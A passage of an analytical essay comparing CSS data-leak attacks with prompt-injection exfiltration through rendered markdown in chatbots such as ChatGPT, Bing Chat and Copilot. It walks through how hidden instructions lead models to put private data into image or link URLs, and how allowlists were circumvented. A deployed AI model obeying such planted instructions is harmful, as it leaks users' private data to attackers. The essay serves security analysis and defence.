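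Researchers kept finding ways round the restrictions. Seevers (2025), in *Making :visited more private*, says that these measures slowed the attacks but did not eliminate them, and announces a different approach for Chrome 136 (see also Chrome, 2025). Chrome now stores each visited link with the site, and the frame within the page, where the user clicked it, and shows the link as visited only there. A hostile page can therefore learn only about clicks made on its own site. Sites may still mark links to their own pages as visited, since they can track those visits anyway.

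According to *Intent to Ship* (2025), in which Seevers asked Chromium's developers to approve the change, it did not cover iOS or Android WebView, the component that displays web pages inside other Android apps. Mozilla supported the idea, while WebKit's developers had not given a position. Chrome's developers planned to lift the old limits on styling once they were confident in the new design.

The partial limit on history sniffing did real good for about fifteen years, and nothing in the record suggests that it made people careless or discouraged a better fix. This counts against any general claim that patching one case is useless. It is weaker evidence about passwords and tokens, because a site can put a secret in any attribute, whereas browsing history sits in one place under the browser's control and pages reach it through one selector. Responsibility also differs, because the page that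 sniffs history belongs to the attacker, so only the browser can protect the user, not an honest site.

### The rule against attribute text in addresses

The CSS function `attr()` reads the text of an attribute, and for years it was useful only for displaying that text on the page. The working group later planned to let stylesheets use it more widely, which raised the danger Atkins described in 2020, that an image address could contain a secret.

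arturjanc (2020), who took part in Chrome's security discussions, argued that the size of a leak matters, in reply to people who saw nothing new in this because third-party CSS was already known to be risky. Stealing a token with ordinary selectors takes thousands of requests, and the user may leave the page before the attack finishes. If `attr()` could supply a URL, a single injected stylesheet could send out every attribute on the page. In an earlier message, arturjanc also pointed to sites that allow inline styles from users after light sanitization. These sites were safe from the classic attacks, but the new feature would have exposed them even if they changed nothing.

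arturjanc agreed with Archibald that private data could be almost anywhere in a page, and that protecting a few sensitive elements would not be enough. The conclusion was the opposite one: browsers should limit what CSS could do with attributes in general. arturjanc at first wanted a list of permitted attributes. By 2022 arturjanc preferred to let `attr()` read any attribute but to keep the result out of addresses unless the site opted in, and called this a reasonable balance, though other risks would remain.

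In April 2024 Atkins reported that Chrome's security staff had accepted this approach, and changed the draft standard to match. *Introducing CSS Values and Units Level 5!* (fantasai, 2024) announced the module's first public draft that September. Two weeks later the CSS Working Group's *Security concerns regarding attr()* recorded a decision on enforcement, under which the browser marks any value from `attr()` as tainted and keeps the mark when the stylesheet stores the value under another name. The browser discards any stylesheet instruction that uses a tainted value in an address.

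The draft still contained this ban when anttijk quoted it in March 2026, but browsers are at different stages of applying it. Chrome's engine had a working prototype by September 2024, according to *Security concerns regarding attr()*. *Implement in terms of argument grammar* (Koivisto, 2026) shows that WebKit's developers were still working on the new `attr()` in March 2026. Firefox's source code includes the shared tests for the rule and lists three expected problems for the test that combines `attr()` with "if" conditions.

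Jia (2025), in *allow attr() to be used for URLs*, complained that the ban cripples the feature. A developer cannot use attr() to load an icon from an address stored in an attribute, even though the whole address is already on the page and is not built from a secret. But arturjanc had shown in 2020 that an attribute could leak without containing a complete address. Chrome and Firefox interpreted a partial address relative to the stylesheet's location, so if the stylesheet came from an attacker's server, any text in the attribute would be sent there too. The ban inconveniences honest developers but blocks the fastest kind of leak. The slow kind, which relies on ordinary selectors, still works.

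### Sites that load an attacker's CSS by accident

Archibald's position assumes that a site decides whose CSS to load. Arshad, Mirheidari and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Style Injection by Relative Path Overwrite*, studied sites that could load an attacker's CSS without having chosen to. Many pages give their stylesheet's location relative to their own address. In relative path overwrite, which Heyes first described in 2014, an attacker sends the victim a link to a genuine page with extra text in its address. The server ignores the extra text and returns the usual page, but the browser uses the altered address to locate the stylesheet and may receive the page itself instead. If the page repeats text from its own address, as error pages often do, the browser may find the attacker's style rules in it and apply them.

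The researchers started from a public archive of more than 1.6 billion pages collected in August 2016. They kept pages from the million most popular sites that used relative stylesheet paths, left out government and military sites, and tested one page from each group of similar pages. They called a page vulnerable if the server returned their injected text where the browser would look for a stylesheet, and exploitable if a real browser then applied it.

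| | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 30,991,702 | 222,443 |
| Vulnerable | 377,043 (1.2%) | 11,986 (5.4%) |
| Exploitable in Chrome | 10,781 (under 0.1%) | 1,106 (0.5%) |
| Exploitable in Internet Explorer | 54,853 (0.2%) | 3,645 (1.6%) |

Popular sites did worse, with about 9 per cent of those in the top 10,000 having a vulnerable page. Attackers could have exploited more than a third of these. Arshad and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they tested only some forms of the attack and never logged in. But they checked only whether the browser fetched a harmless test image, so the figures do not measure how many of these pages held anything worth stealing.

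Most vulnerable pages could not be exploited because a line at the top of the file declared a modern document type. This puts the browser into standards mode, in which it does not treat an HTML page as a stylesheet. Only 2.9 per cent of vulnerable pages were exploitable in Chrome, compared with 14.5 per cent in Internet Explorer, where an attacker could load the page in a frame and force the browser into an older mode. Sites could prevent this with common security headers. One header, which forbids other sites to frame a page, protected 4,999 vulnerable pages on 391 sites, though another 34 sites had set it incorrectly. A second header instructs the browser not to guess a file's type. Firefox, Edge and Internet Explorer followed it in the researchers' tests, but Chrome, Safari and Opera still applied the injected styles.

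These results suggest that more people shared the responsibility than the advice "do not load CSS you do not trust" implies. Browser makers had written the rule that protected most of the vulnerable pages, and sites benefited from it if they declared a modern document type, even if their owners had never heard of the attack. Many owners of exploitable sites had not written the faulty code themselves. The researchers traced 1,197 of the affected sites to four content management systems, the packages that people install to run a website, and found that the latest versions of all four were exploitable. When the paper appeared, only one of the four vendors had replied to the researchers' warning.

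### The position the working group reached

The CSS Working Group closed Jaenisch's request on 22 January 2020 without changing anything. The minutes, posted by McCormack (2020), show little disagreement. One member said it sounded like a framework bug, another doubted that CSS was the weakest link in an attack with so many steps, and Baron repeated that sites probably should not include untrusted CSS. Atkins explained that the group saw no way to stop the leak short of abolishing attribute selectors, since boxes other than password fields could expose typed text too. Atkins blamed the combination of frameworks that copy typed text into attributes and sites that apply third-party CSS they don't control, and considered the second the worse mistake. Mozilla closed its own report on the same grounds.

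In practice, browsers treat a stylesheet as trusted code, and a site that allows one takes on the risk. The later rules on browsing history and `attr()` limit how much data a hostile stylesheet can take, but they do not make it safe to load. The users whose data is at stake have no say in whether the site loads it. Some sites have taken precautions. Wikimedia's developers, whose wiki software accepts CSS from its users, changed their sanitizer to remove addresses built with `attr()` when no major browser supported them.

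## How a chatbot's answer carries data out

In a rendered-markdown leak, the attacker depends on the model to write a data-bearing address and on the renderer to request it.

### From a hidden instruction to a request

Suppose a user has been discussing a client's tax affairs with a chatbot, and then asks it to summarise a web page on which a stranger has left a comment. The leak takes five steps:

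1. The attacker, who wrote the comment, has hidden an instruction in it and set up a server that records every request it receives.
2. The user asks for the summary, and the comment enters the model's context alongside the earlier conversation.
3. The model follows the instruction. It writes the summary and adds the markdown for an image, whose address names the attacker's server and contains details of the client's tax affairs.
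4. The renderer converts the answer to HTML and requests the image in order to draw it.
5. The attacker reads the details in the server's log.

The fourth step sends the details out. Until then, they have only moved from the user's conversation into an answer for the same user. The model has not contacted the attacker's server, and in a simple chatbot it cannot contact any server. If the program showed the answer as plain text, the details would go no further.

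The attacker never accesses the user's account or computer. The model finds and copies the data. It must also encode the data in characters that a URL allows, and it may get this wrong. The renderer handles the image like any other. The user has only asked an ordinary question, and the answer can look normal.

### Images, links and previews

An image, a link and a link preview can all carry the same address, but they ask different things of the user.

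| Part of the answer | What causes the request | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The renderer draws the answer | Nothing beyond viewing the answer |
| Link | The user follows it | Click |
| Link with a preview | Software fetches the linked page to build the preview | Possibly nothing |

A link gives the user a chance to stop the leak, but not a very good one, because its visible text can be anything and it appears in an answer from an assistant the user has chosen to trust. In May 2026, researchers at Permiso Security reported that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, it loaded images from the page automatically and showed the page's links as live links. The Hacker News (2026) described the main danger as phishing, in which a deceptive link takes the user to a page that asks for a password or payment. Such a link can harm the user even if its address contains no private data.

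Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a 2025 attack in which researchers made another user's GitHub Copilot Chat copy material from a private code repository into a link's address. The researchers had no access to the repository, but Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it. The data left when that person clicked the link.

Many messaging programs show a link preview, a small box with a title and often a picture, beside a link. To fill the box, either the user's device or the messaging company's server has to fetch the linked page, and this can happen as soon as the link appears. The request contains the full address either way. If a chatbot posts its answers in such a program, refusing to click on strange links may not protect the user.

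The user may also have to act earlier, to bring the attacker's text into the conversation. In the first published attack of this kind on ChatGPT, the victim had to visit the attacker's website and paste text from it into the chat. An attack that needs these steps is not zero-click, even if the image loads without a click.

### ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat

In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, software engineer Roman Samoilenko describes testing that attack on the version of ChatGPT dated 14 March 2023. A script on a website adds a hidden instruction to whatever a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the model adds a transparent one-pixel image to its answer. In one demonstration, the image's address contained code that ChatGPT had just corrected for the user. In another, the instruction stayed in force, so each later answer sent out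 the user's latest question.

Samoilenko noted that ChatGPT's answers vary, so an instruction that worked once could fail the next time. The topic of the conversation and the wording of the user's questions also affected the result. The model readily copied prompts and code into the address, but Samoilenko found it very difficult to get passwords or the secret keys that programs use copied there. If the service was busy and the answer appeared slowly, the user might notice something odd. Samoilenko thought users had some responsibility to check what they pasted, but also that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, should stop it from answering with images.

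Willison (2023) drew attention to the attack on 14 April, in a blog note with the same title. Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the plugin demonstration of May 2023, had reported the same weakness to OpenAI in early April. At the time, OpenAI had no bug bounty programme (paying outsiders for reporting flaws), and Rehberger recalls "little traction or appetite to fix the problem" in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a 2026 post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

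OpenAI introduced its first countermeasure about eight months later, in December 2023. The day before, Rehberger had still extracted a conversation from ChatGPT in a live demonstration with a consenting victim. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the web version now checked an image's address with OpenAI before loading the image. The check let some unsuitable addresses through, and the iPhone app did not have it. OpenAI strengthened its protection around August 2025. In 2026, Rehberger judged that attacks had become more complex but that this was "not a solved problem".

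Microsoft acted faster on Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger shows that a comment or advertisement on the page was enough to take over the conversation. The image appeared two exchanges later, which shows that an injected instruction can take effect after a delay. Its address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, and a secret from further down the page. Someone who could only post a comment had therefore obtained other text from the page the victim was viewing.

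Rehberger reported this to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that a fix was in place. The 2026 post dates the fix to May, so Microsoft may have applied it some weeks before telling him. At least part of the fix was a Content Security Policy that allowed images from only a few of Microsoft's own domains.

By 2024 Rehberger had found the same weakness in a tool for programmers, GitHub Copilot Chat. The version Rehberger tested was a code editor add-on that sent the user's source code and questions to a language model and displayed the markdown that came back. Programmers often open code written by strangers, and Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes how an instruction in a source file could make the assistant put information from earlier in the chat into an image's address. GitHub received the report on 25 February 2024, replied on 6 March that it was already tracking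 the bug, and confirmed a fix on 12 June, after Rehberger had asked about progress. It seemed to Rehberger that Copilot Chat no longer displayed markdown images at all, but Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes the fix as a block on images from untrusted domains.

| Product | Data exposed in the demonstration | Report to the company | Fix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user's questions and corrected code | Early April 2023 | December 2023 (partial, web version only) | About 8 months |
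| Bing Chat | Text of the open page and a summary of the chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Up to 10 weeks |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Information from earlier in the chat | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Up to 15 weeks |

In each case, the visible fix changed what the display would load. None of the three companies could promise that its model would ignore instructions in a web page or source file. In the Copilot post, Rehberger wrote that "there is no deterministic mitigation for prompt injection", meaning none that works every time. Rehberger advised either displaying no images or links, or keeping an allowlist of domains. The post also advised warning users that they could not trust answers based on a stranger's code.

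### Willison's three conditions

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a general account of when a system built on a language model can leak data. An attacker can steal data if the system combines three things:

- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

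Bing Chat had all three: it could see the user's page and conversation, it read strangers' comments, and its display fetched images from any host. The job applicant with the doctored CV, by contrast, had no way to get data out.

The three conditions do not guarantee theft, because the model must also follow the attacker's instructions. Willison writes only that there is "a very good chance" it will, since these systems do not behave the same way every time. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95 per cent of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. He argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions.

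The way out is usually easier to remove than the private data or the untrusted content. People want an assistant because it can read their email and search the web, so taking away either would destroy much of the product, while few users would miss images from unknown hosts. Willison lists fourteen affected products and features from April 2023 to February 2025, including Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, xAI's Grok and the iOS app for Anthropic's Claude. He says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out, but OpenAI, whose chatbot is first on the list, was slower than "promptly" suggests.

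Developers can easily misjudge whether a product meets the second condition. Willison's collection *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* includes a 2025 case in which Noma Security attacked Salesforce's Agentforce assistant through a sales enquiry form that anyone on the internet could fill in. By the time an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, Noma's text looked like an internal business record. The assistant's answer included an image whose address contained the email addresses of other potential customers. Salesforce has since tightened its rules on which addresses the assistant may use.

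The third condition covers much more than rendered markdown. An agent, a system whose model can use tools as well as write answers, may be able to open web pages, send messages or post replies. In November 2025 researchers reported leaks from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, through displayed images and through its built-in browser. Blocking outside images would stop only the first. Google listed data theft by prompt injection among the known issues it was working on. Rendered markdown is unusual because it can leak data even from a chatbot that has no such tools, which users and developers may not think of as able to send anything.

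### How NVIDIA tests for the leak

By 2025 developers knew the leak well enough to test for it routinely. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe a method from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They tried it on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches the web and a user's documents, summarises the results, refines the summary in further steps and writes a report.

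Ghosh and colleagues insert malicious text directly into the search results, then examine the system's output at three stages: the first summary, the refined summary and the final report. If they instead planted a malicious document among the user's files and no harmful link turned up in the report, the developers wouldn't know whether the model had resisted the instruction or the search had never retrieved the document.

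In the markdown test, the inserted text is meant to make the assistant add to the report an image and a link whose URLs contain a user's email address and ID number. An output scores 1 if the image and link appear with test values filled in, and 0.5 if they appear with the blanks unfilled. This scoring distinguishes copying a URL, which leaks nothing private, from filling in the blanks, which a real theft requires. Known attacks put far more detail into the URL, but Ghosh and colleagues chose a simple task because it is easier to score.

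Another language model, GPT-4.1, did the scoring. On a sample of 99 final reports from the whole set of tests, it agreed exactly with human judges 77 per cent of the time and came within half a point 98 per cent of the time. Its average score was a little lower than theirs, so the published scores may slightly understate the risk.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 21 different attacks in each of their 22 scenarios and ran each attack five times. Across all scenarios where the malicious text came from search results, the average score fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Repeated rewriting evidently removed some of the planted material. But the researchers still found it fairly easy to make the assistant include unrelated links and phrases, and had expected a powerful reasoning model to resist more.

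They then added an instruction to the final stage telling the model to leave out links and text unrelated to the user's topic. This cut the average score by about half in the scenarios they retested, but the attack still succeeded at least once in each. A few sentences of instruction therefore help, but not enough for a company that has to stop a persistent attacker.

The test covers the third of the five steps but not the fourth. Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent as "rendering" links, but they score only the text of the report, not whether a program then fetched the image. A high score therefore means only that the model would supply an address containing data. They also put the malicious text in the search results themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an attacker could get it there.

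### Hidden instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) is one of the first large counts of such instructions on real websites. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied further examples. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other innocent matches, the researchers were left with 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

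They sorted the instructions by apparent aim, and some fell into more than one group:

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
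| Obtain data | 13 |

Thirteen, fewer than one in a thousand, sought data. Nine of them asked the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, and the other four asked for secrets. These were typically blunt requests, which do not by themselves give the attacker a way to receive the answer.

Website operators had put about 78 per cent of the instructions on their own sites, often to keep out AI systems that collect text.

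Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages, using 100 of the instructions and presenting each page in four ways. When the page was plain text, the models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the smallest models did so in 8 per cent. When the page kept its HTML, which can show that a passage is invisible to readers, the models followed the instruction in 1.1 per cent of trials. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it.

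These rates are much lower than the NVIDIA study's results might suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Khodayari and colleagues used attacks they found on the web, many of them crude and repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of the total. Ghosh and colleagues had specialists write attacks for one particular system, then generated variants with purpose-built software. A thief who wanted a particular company's data would work more like the specialists.

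The count is also a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised wording, other languages and instructions that a site shows only to AI visitors. More importantly for data theft, Common Crawl contains only public pages. It excludes private inboxes, company documents and sales records, where an attacker's text would be closest to data worth stealing. The study shows that theft is a rare aim on the open web, but it provides little evidence of how often people try it by email.

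Google reached a similar result when it scanned Common Crawl. It found a small number of instructions aimed at data theft and judged them less sophisticated than the rest. Its published example appeared to be a website author's experiment. It did not find many advanced attacks, such as ones that reused methods researchers published in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of the instructions told the AI to collect data such as login details and send it to an email address. That would work only on an agent that can send email, so these instructions were not attempts to leak data through rendered markdown.

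Google also found that the malicious category, which includes vandalism as well as theft, grew by 32 per cent over the three months from November 2025 to February 2026. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI makes them cheaper.

### Demonstrations and thefts

Samoilenko, Rehberger and researchers at Legit Security and Noma Security showed that a leak was possible using their own accounts, test data or consenting victims. Rehberger and the two companies' researchers reported their findings to the makers. Researchers continue to find such leaks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (November 2026) reported one that got past a protective setting in ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since patched. Neither web study identifies a victim whose data a criminal obtained through a displayed image or link.

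Public records can blur the difference between a demonstration and a theft. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers the flaw in Copilot Chat that researchers disclosed that year. It classes the flaw as an incident with "realized harm", on the grounds that private code and secrets had leaked, but the code leaked in a demonstration. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate how much criminals have stolen.

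However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. Theft through an image would also be hard for outsiders to detect, since the victim sees a normal answer and the stolen data appears only in the thief's log. The company that runs the chatbot has a better chance of noticing. When OpenAI began checking image addresses in 2023, Rehberger pointed out that the checks passed through OpenAI's own server, so the company could look for attacks in its records.

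## Whether stylesheet leaks are a precedent for chatbot leaks

Stylesheet leaks could be a precedent for chatbot leaks in three senses. They could be a historical source, if the people who discovered chatbot leaks got the idea from them. They could be a warning, if a developer who knew about stylesheet leaks in 2022 should have expected trouble once chatbots began to display images. Or they could be a guide to remedies, if what browser makers learned about stopping stylesheet leaks helps with chatbot leaks. These claims need different evidence. For example, a developer could have foreseen chatbot leaks from work that their discoverers had never read.

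### Who has compared the two leaks

Little suggests that chatbot leaks came out of CSS research. Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (Embrace The Red, 2026) traces leaks through displayed images to two 2023 reports, Rehberger's own on Bing Chat and Samoilenko's on ChatGPT. The Bing Chat report called the weakness "Image Markdown Injection", which links it to injection flaws in general rather than to stylesheets. Willison called Samoilenko's attack "ingenious" and "new" when publicising it. None of this is evidence of a debt to CSS, though there may still be one, since people do not always record where an idea came from.

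Authors who do connect chatbots with older web attacks tend to choose attacks other than stylesheet leaks. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) survey how language models revive known web flaws. They match each of ten language-model risks listed by the Open Web Application Security Project, a community group that publishes security guidance, to older kinds of weakness. They say the models bring back attacks including cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and clickjacking. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) also draws a comparison with cross-site scripting. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that combined an AI-specific weakness with "two classic web security bugs", one of which let in HTML.

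Two researchers combined CSS and AI in 2026, though each did so within a single attack. Heyes used CSS to show the reader of an email one text while the model in an AI browser received another. Rehberger got Copilot to write a stylesheet that sent data out.

No published author appears to have argued that attribute-selector leaks are a precedent for chatbot leaks, so the argument below is original. The best objections to it come from people writing about other subjects, mostly browsers.

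### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A format that people think of as only presentational can cause requests to outside servers.
2. Those requests can depend on private data.
3. An outsider can influence the formatting.
4. So whoever builds the display must guard it as a way out for data, even while also trying to keep hostile instructions from getting in.

The premises are true of both leaks. CSS attribute selectors cause requests that depend on a page's attributes, and a chatbot's answer can contain an image whose address the model has filled with the user's data. But the two leaks could still differ so much that experience with one is of little use for the other.

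The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that keeping hostile input out is not enough by itself. This assumption is less certain for CSS than for chatbots, so the conclusion is stronger for chatbots. A site can refuse all stylesheets from outsiders without losing anything its visitors would notice, but a chatbot that refused to read anything written by outsiders could not summarise a web page or answer a question about an email.

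A sceptic could accept the claim about presentational formats and still say that CSS has nothing to do with chatbot leaks. An image in a chatbot's answer loads from an address like any other image, and marketing companies had been tracking email this way for years. A developer who knew about tracking images already knew that displaying an image contacts its host.

Archibald's *Third party CSS is not safe* could even have misled such a developer. It treats an outside image as harmless because the image can affect only its own box on the page. That is right when the site's developers have written the image's address. In a chatbot leak, the model writes the address, and the harm comes from the address rather than the picture.

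CSS research shows that parts of a format other than images can also cause requests. For example, in autumn 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a feature that displays model-written HTML inside the chat. Its developers had evidently considered images, because the feature removed image tags. But it left stylesheets in place, and a stylesheet can request a background image or a font.

Embrace The Red describes how a shared Word document with hidden instructions could exploit this. When the user opened the document and greeted Copilot, Copilot searched the user's mail for a particular message and wrote a page whose stylesheet requested a font from an address containing the message's contents. The user normally had to open the preview, but the hidden instructions could also get Copilot to open it. Rehberger reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

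A team that knew the CSS research would have had good reason to check stylesheets as well as images. However, the attack put the data straight into a URL rather than using an attribute selector.

### Testing a value and copying it

The biggest difference between the two leaks is that a CSS selector tests a value, while a chatbot's model copies or paraphrases it.

Suppose a page holds a random token of 32 hexadecimal characters. Each character has 16 equally likely values, so it holds 4 bits (2⁴ = 16), and the whole token holds 128. An attacker who learns which of 16 CSS rules matched gains 4 bits, or one character, and so needs 32 successive answers to get the whole token. A single URL that carries data can hold all 32 characters.

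| Possibilities that one answer decides between | Bits per answer | Answers needed for the token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 |
| 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 1 |

Using more rules in each round reduces the number of rounds, but the number of rules grows much faster than the number of rounds falls. To get the whole token in one round, a stylesheet would need a separate rule for every possible token, which is more than any computer could store, whereas a model that can read the token needs no rules.

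This is a serious objection to using attribute selectors as a precedent, but a weaker one to using CSS as a whole, because people who work on CSS saw the same difference between two of its features. Hu (2020), in *Security concerns regarding attr()*, reported the worry that the extended `attr()` function, which can copy an attribute's text, would be a "much easier-to-use weapon" than selectors, which have to extract it character by character. The CSS working group answered with the rule that anttijk quoted, which forbids attribute text in web addresses. When the extended function arrived in Chrome 133, *advanced attr* described it as a long-wanted feature with "some limitations for security purposes".

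Despite the ban, attackers could still use ordinary selectors to choose between addresses they had written in advance. Something very similar has happened twice with AI assistants.

In the 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, a researcher used images to leak private text. GitHub let the chat load images only from its own domains, and outside images had to pass through its image proxy, a server that fetches pictures on the user's behalf. The proxy accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed in advance, and the model could not produce a signature, so it could not invent a working address with data in it. According to Legit Security, the researcher got round this by preparing one signed address for each letter and symbol. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images, and the order of the requests revealed it. The researcher also had to stop the browser from reusing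 its saved copy of a repeated image, because a reused image sends no new request. The 2018 "CSS keylogger" had missed repeated letters for the same reason. GitHub fixed the flaw in August 2025 by no longer displaying images in the chat.

Each of these images can carry one hexadecimal character, or 4 bits, so a 32-character token would need 32 images, as many requests as the selector attack. But the model can put all 32 in one answer, because the whole token is already in its context. An attacker using stylesheets has to see each request before writing the next set of rules.

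The other case, which Willison described in July 2026, leaks data through repeated exchanges with the attacker's server, as a selector attack does. Anthropic had restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages to exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which blocked any address Claude had composed from private data. Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with more links, and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among 26 letters reveals about 4.7 bits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following these links. This was not a rendered-markdown leak, because the data left through a tool rather than the display, but the limit on addresses failed in the same way.

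Attribute selectors are quite a good model of a chatbot that can only choose among fixed addresses, but not of one that can compose any address. Companies impose that restriction when they try to fix the leak, so the CSS research is more useful for judging remedies than for understanding the original attack. Its lesson is that banning composed addresses greatly reduces how much data can leak with each request, but some can still get out if the attacker can offer a choice of addresses and see which ones the software requests.

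Counting bits leaves out one advantage of models. A model can summarise a long document in a sentence and put that sentence in a URL, or search a mailbox for the one message worth stealing, whereas a CSS selector can only test attributes already on the page. Summarising does not help an attacker steal a token, since one wrong character makes it useless, but a summary of someone's tax affairs may be as damaging as the full text.

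### Instructions that a model may not follow

An outsider can influence the formatting in both stylesheet and chatbot leaks, but less reliably in chatbot leaks. A browser applies a valid style rule every time, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction or follow only part of it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore gave half marks for a link whose blanks the model had not filled in.

Refusals protect people, but less well against an attacker who can keep trying than against one who has only one chance. If an instruction works on 1 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists a message once may well resist it again, and the company may notice the attack and block it. But an attacker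 can also learn from failures and change the wording.

Stylesheet and chatbot leaks also differ less in reliability than they seem to. Cached images, requests that arrive out of order and competing style rules make stylesheet leaks unreliable, and researchers still count them as leaks.

Predictability matters more to defenders. Because a browser follows CSS exactly, the working group could write one rule about attribute text in addresses and expect any browser that implements it to apply it every time. Nobody can write such a rule for what a model will say, but a company can write one for its display, which is ordinary software. The unpredictability of models therefore makes the attacks less comparable, but it also gives companies more reason to guard the display.

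The other difference is that an attacker who gets a stylesheet onto a page has written the rules in it, whereas a chatbot attacker writes a request in ordinary language and depends on the model to produce the image or link. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* considers the same difference for scripts. In reflected cross-site scripting (XSS), a website repeats text from a visitor's request in the page it sends back, and if the text contains a script, the browser runs it. In the paper's demonstration, the attacker gave a chatbot a disguised script, the model wrote it out in its answer, and the browser ran it as part of the chat page. The paper calls this "LLM-mediated reflected XSS". The browser cannot distinguish text written by the model from text written by the attacker, so it treats both the same way.

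So the extra step makes no difference to the renderer, but it does change what the attacker can reach. Singh and colleagues group prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate access on their behalf. A style rule can only test what the site has already put on the page, whereas a model often has the user's permissions. In the Copilot Chat attack, the researcher also got the assistant to search all of the victim's code for a cloud access key and send out the result. The chatbot attacker has a harder first step than the CSS attacker, but may get far more data.

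### Whether anyone can guard the way out

The best argument against the conclusion dates from 2011, when Zalewski, a security researcher, considered what attackers would do once browsers could block hostile scripts. Zalewski thought attempts to restrict where a page may send data were "very unlikely to be successful", even on pages where no hostile script could run, because browsers disclose information by so many indirect routes. For example, when a user follows a link, the browser may tell the new site the address of the previous page. Other sites can also learn a surprising amount about a page by measuring how long the browser takes to load and draw things.

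An attacker may not need an outside server. In one of Zalewski's examples, a shop's web page shows the customer's home address, and injected markup makes that address part of a product review, which the customer submits by mistake. The attacker can then read the address on the shop's own site.

In 2020 arturjanc made a similar point about the extended `attr()`, calling leaks through URLs "just one example". Suppose a page displays another company's advertisement in a frame, and one of the frame's attributes contains the user's ID number. An injected style could set the frame's width to that number, and the advertisement's script could read the width. The leak would need no image, and even a strict Content Security Policy would not stop it.

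The product review attack already has a counterpart in AI assistants. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works on a user's files, could by default contact only a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own service. Willison reported in January 2026 that the security company Prompt Armor had found a way to make the assistant upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

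These examples show that a company should not rely only on blocking the routes by which data can leave, but they are no reason to leave those routes open. Zalewski was thinking about full web pages, with forms, frames and scripts from several companies. A simple chatbot's answer needs only text, headings, tables and perhaps pictures, so it offers far fewer indirect routes. An assistant becomes more comparable to Zalewski's pages as it gains tools that can open sites and send files.

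The other places to defend are also worse, since an assistant needs private data and outside text to be useful. Rehberger calls the outside channel the only part of Copilot that is "realistically enforceable". Browser makers have not fully accepted Zalewski's pessimism either. They adopted the rule against attribute text in addresses, and Chrome's developers proposed small changes to how browsers read HTML and interpret addresses to blunt an attack he had described. It therefore follows only that guarding the display is necessary, and a company that does so will still have other routes to defend.

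### Older leaks that fit better

Besides attribute-selector leaks, a developer could have learned from four others that don't depend on guessing an attribute's value. Each resembles chatbot leaks more closely than attribute-selector leaks do in at least one respect.

| Leak | Premise it matches more closely than attribute selectors do |
|---|---|
| Internet Explorer's cross-origin CSS flaw (2010) | Requests can depend on private data: the browser copies page text instead of testing it |
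| Unclosed HTML tags (2011) | The same, with an ordinary image as the carrier |
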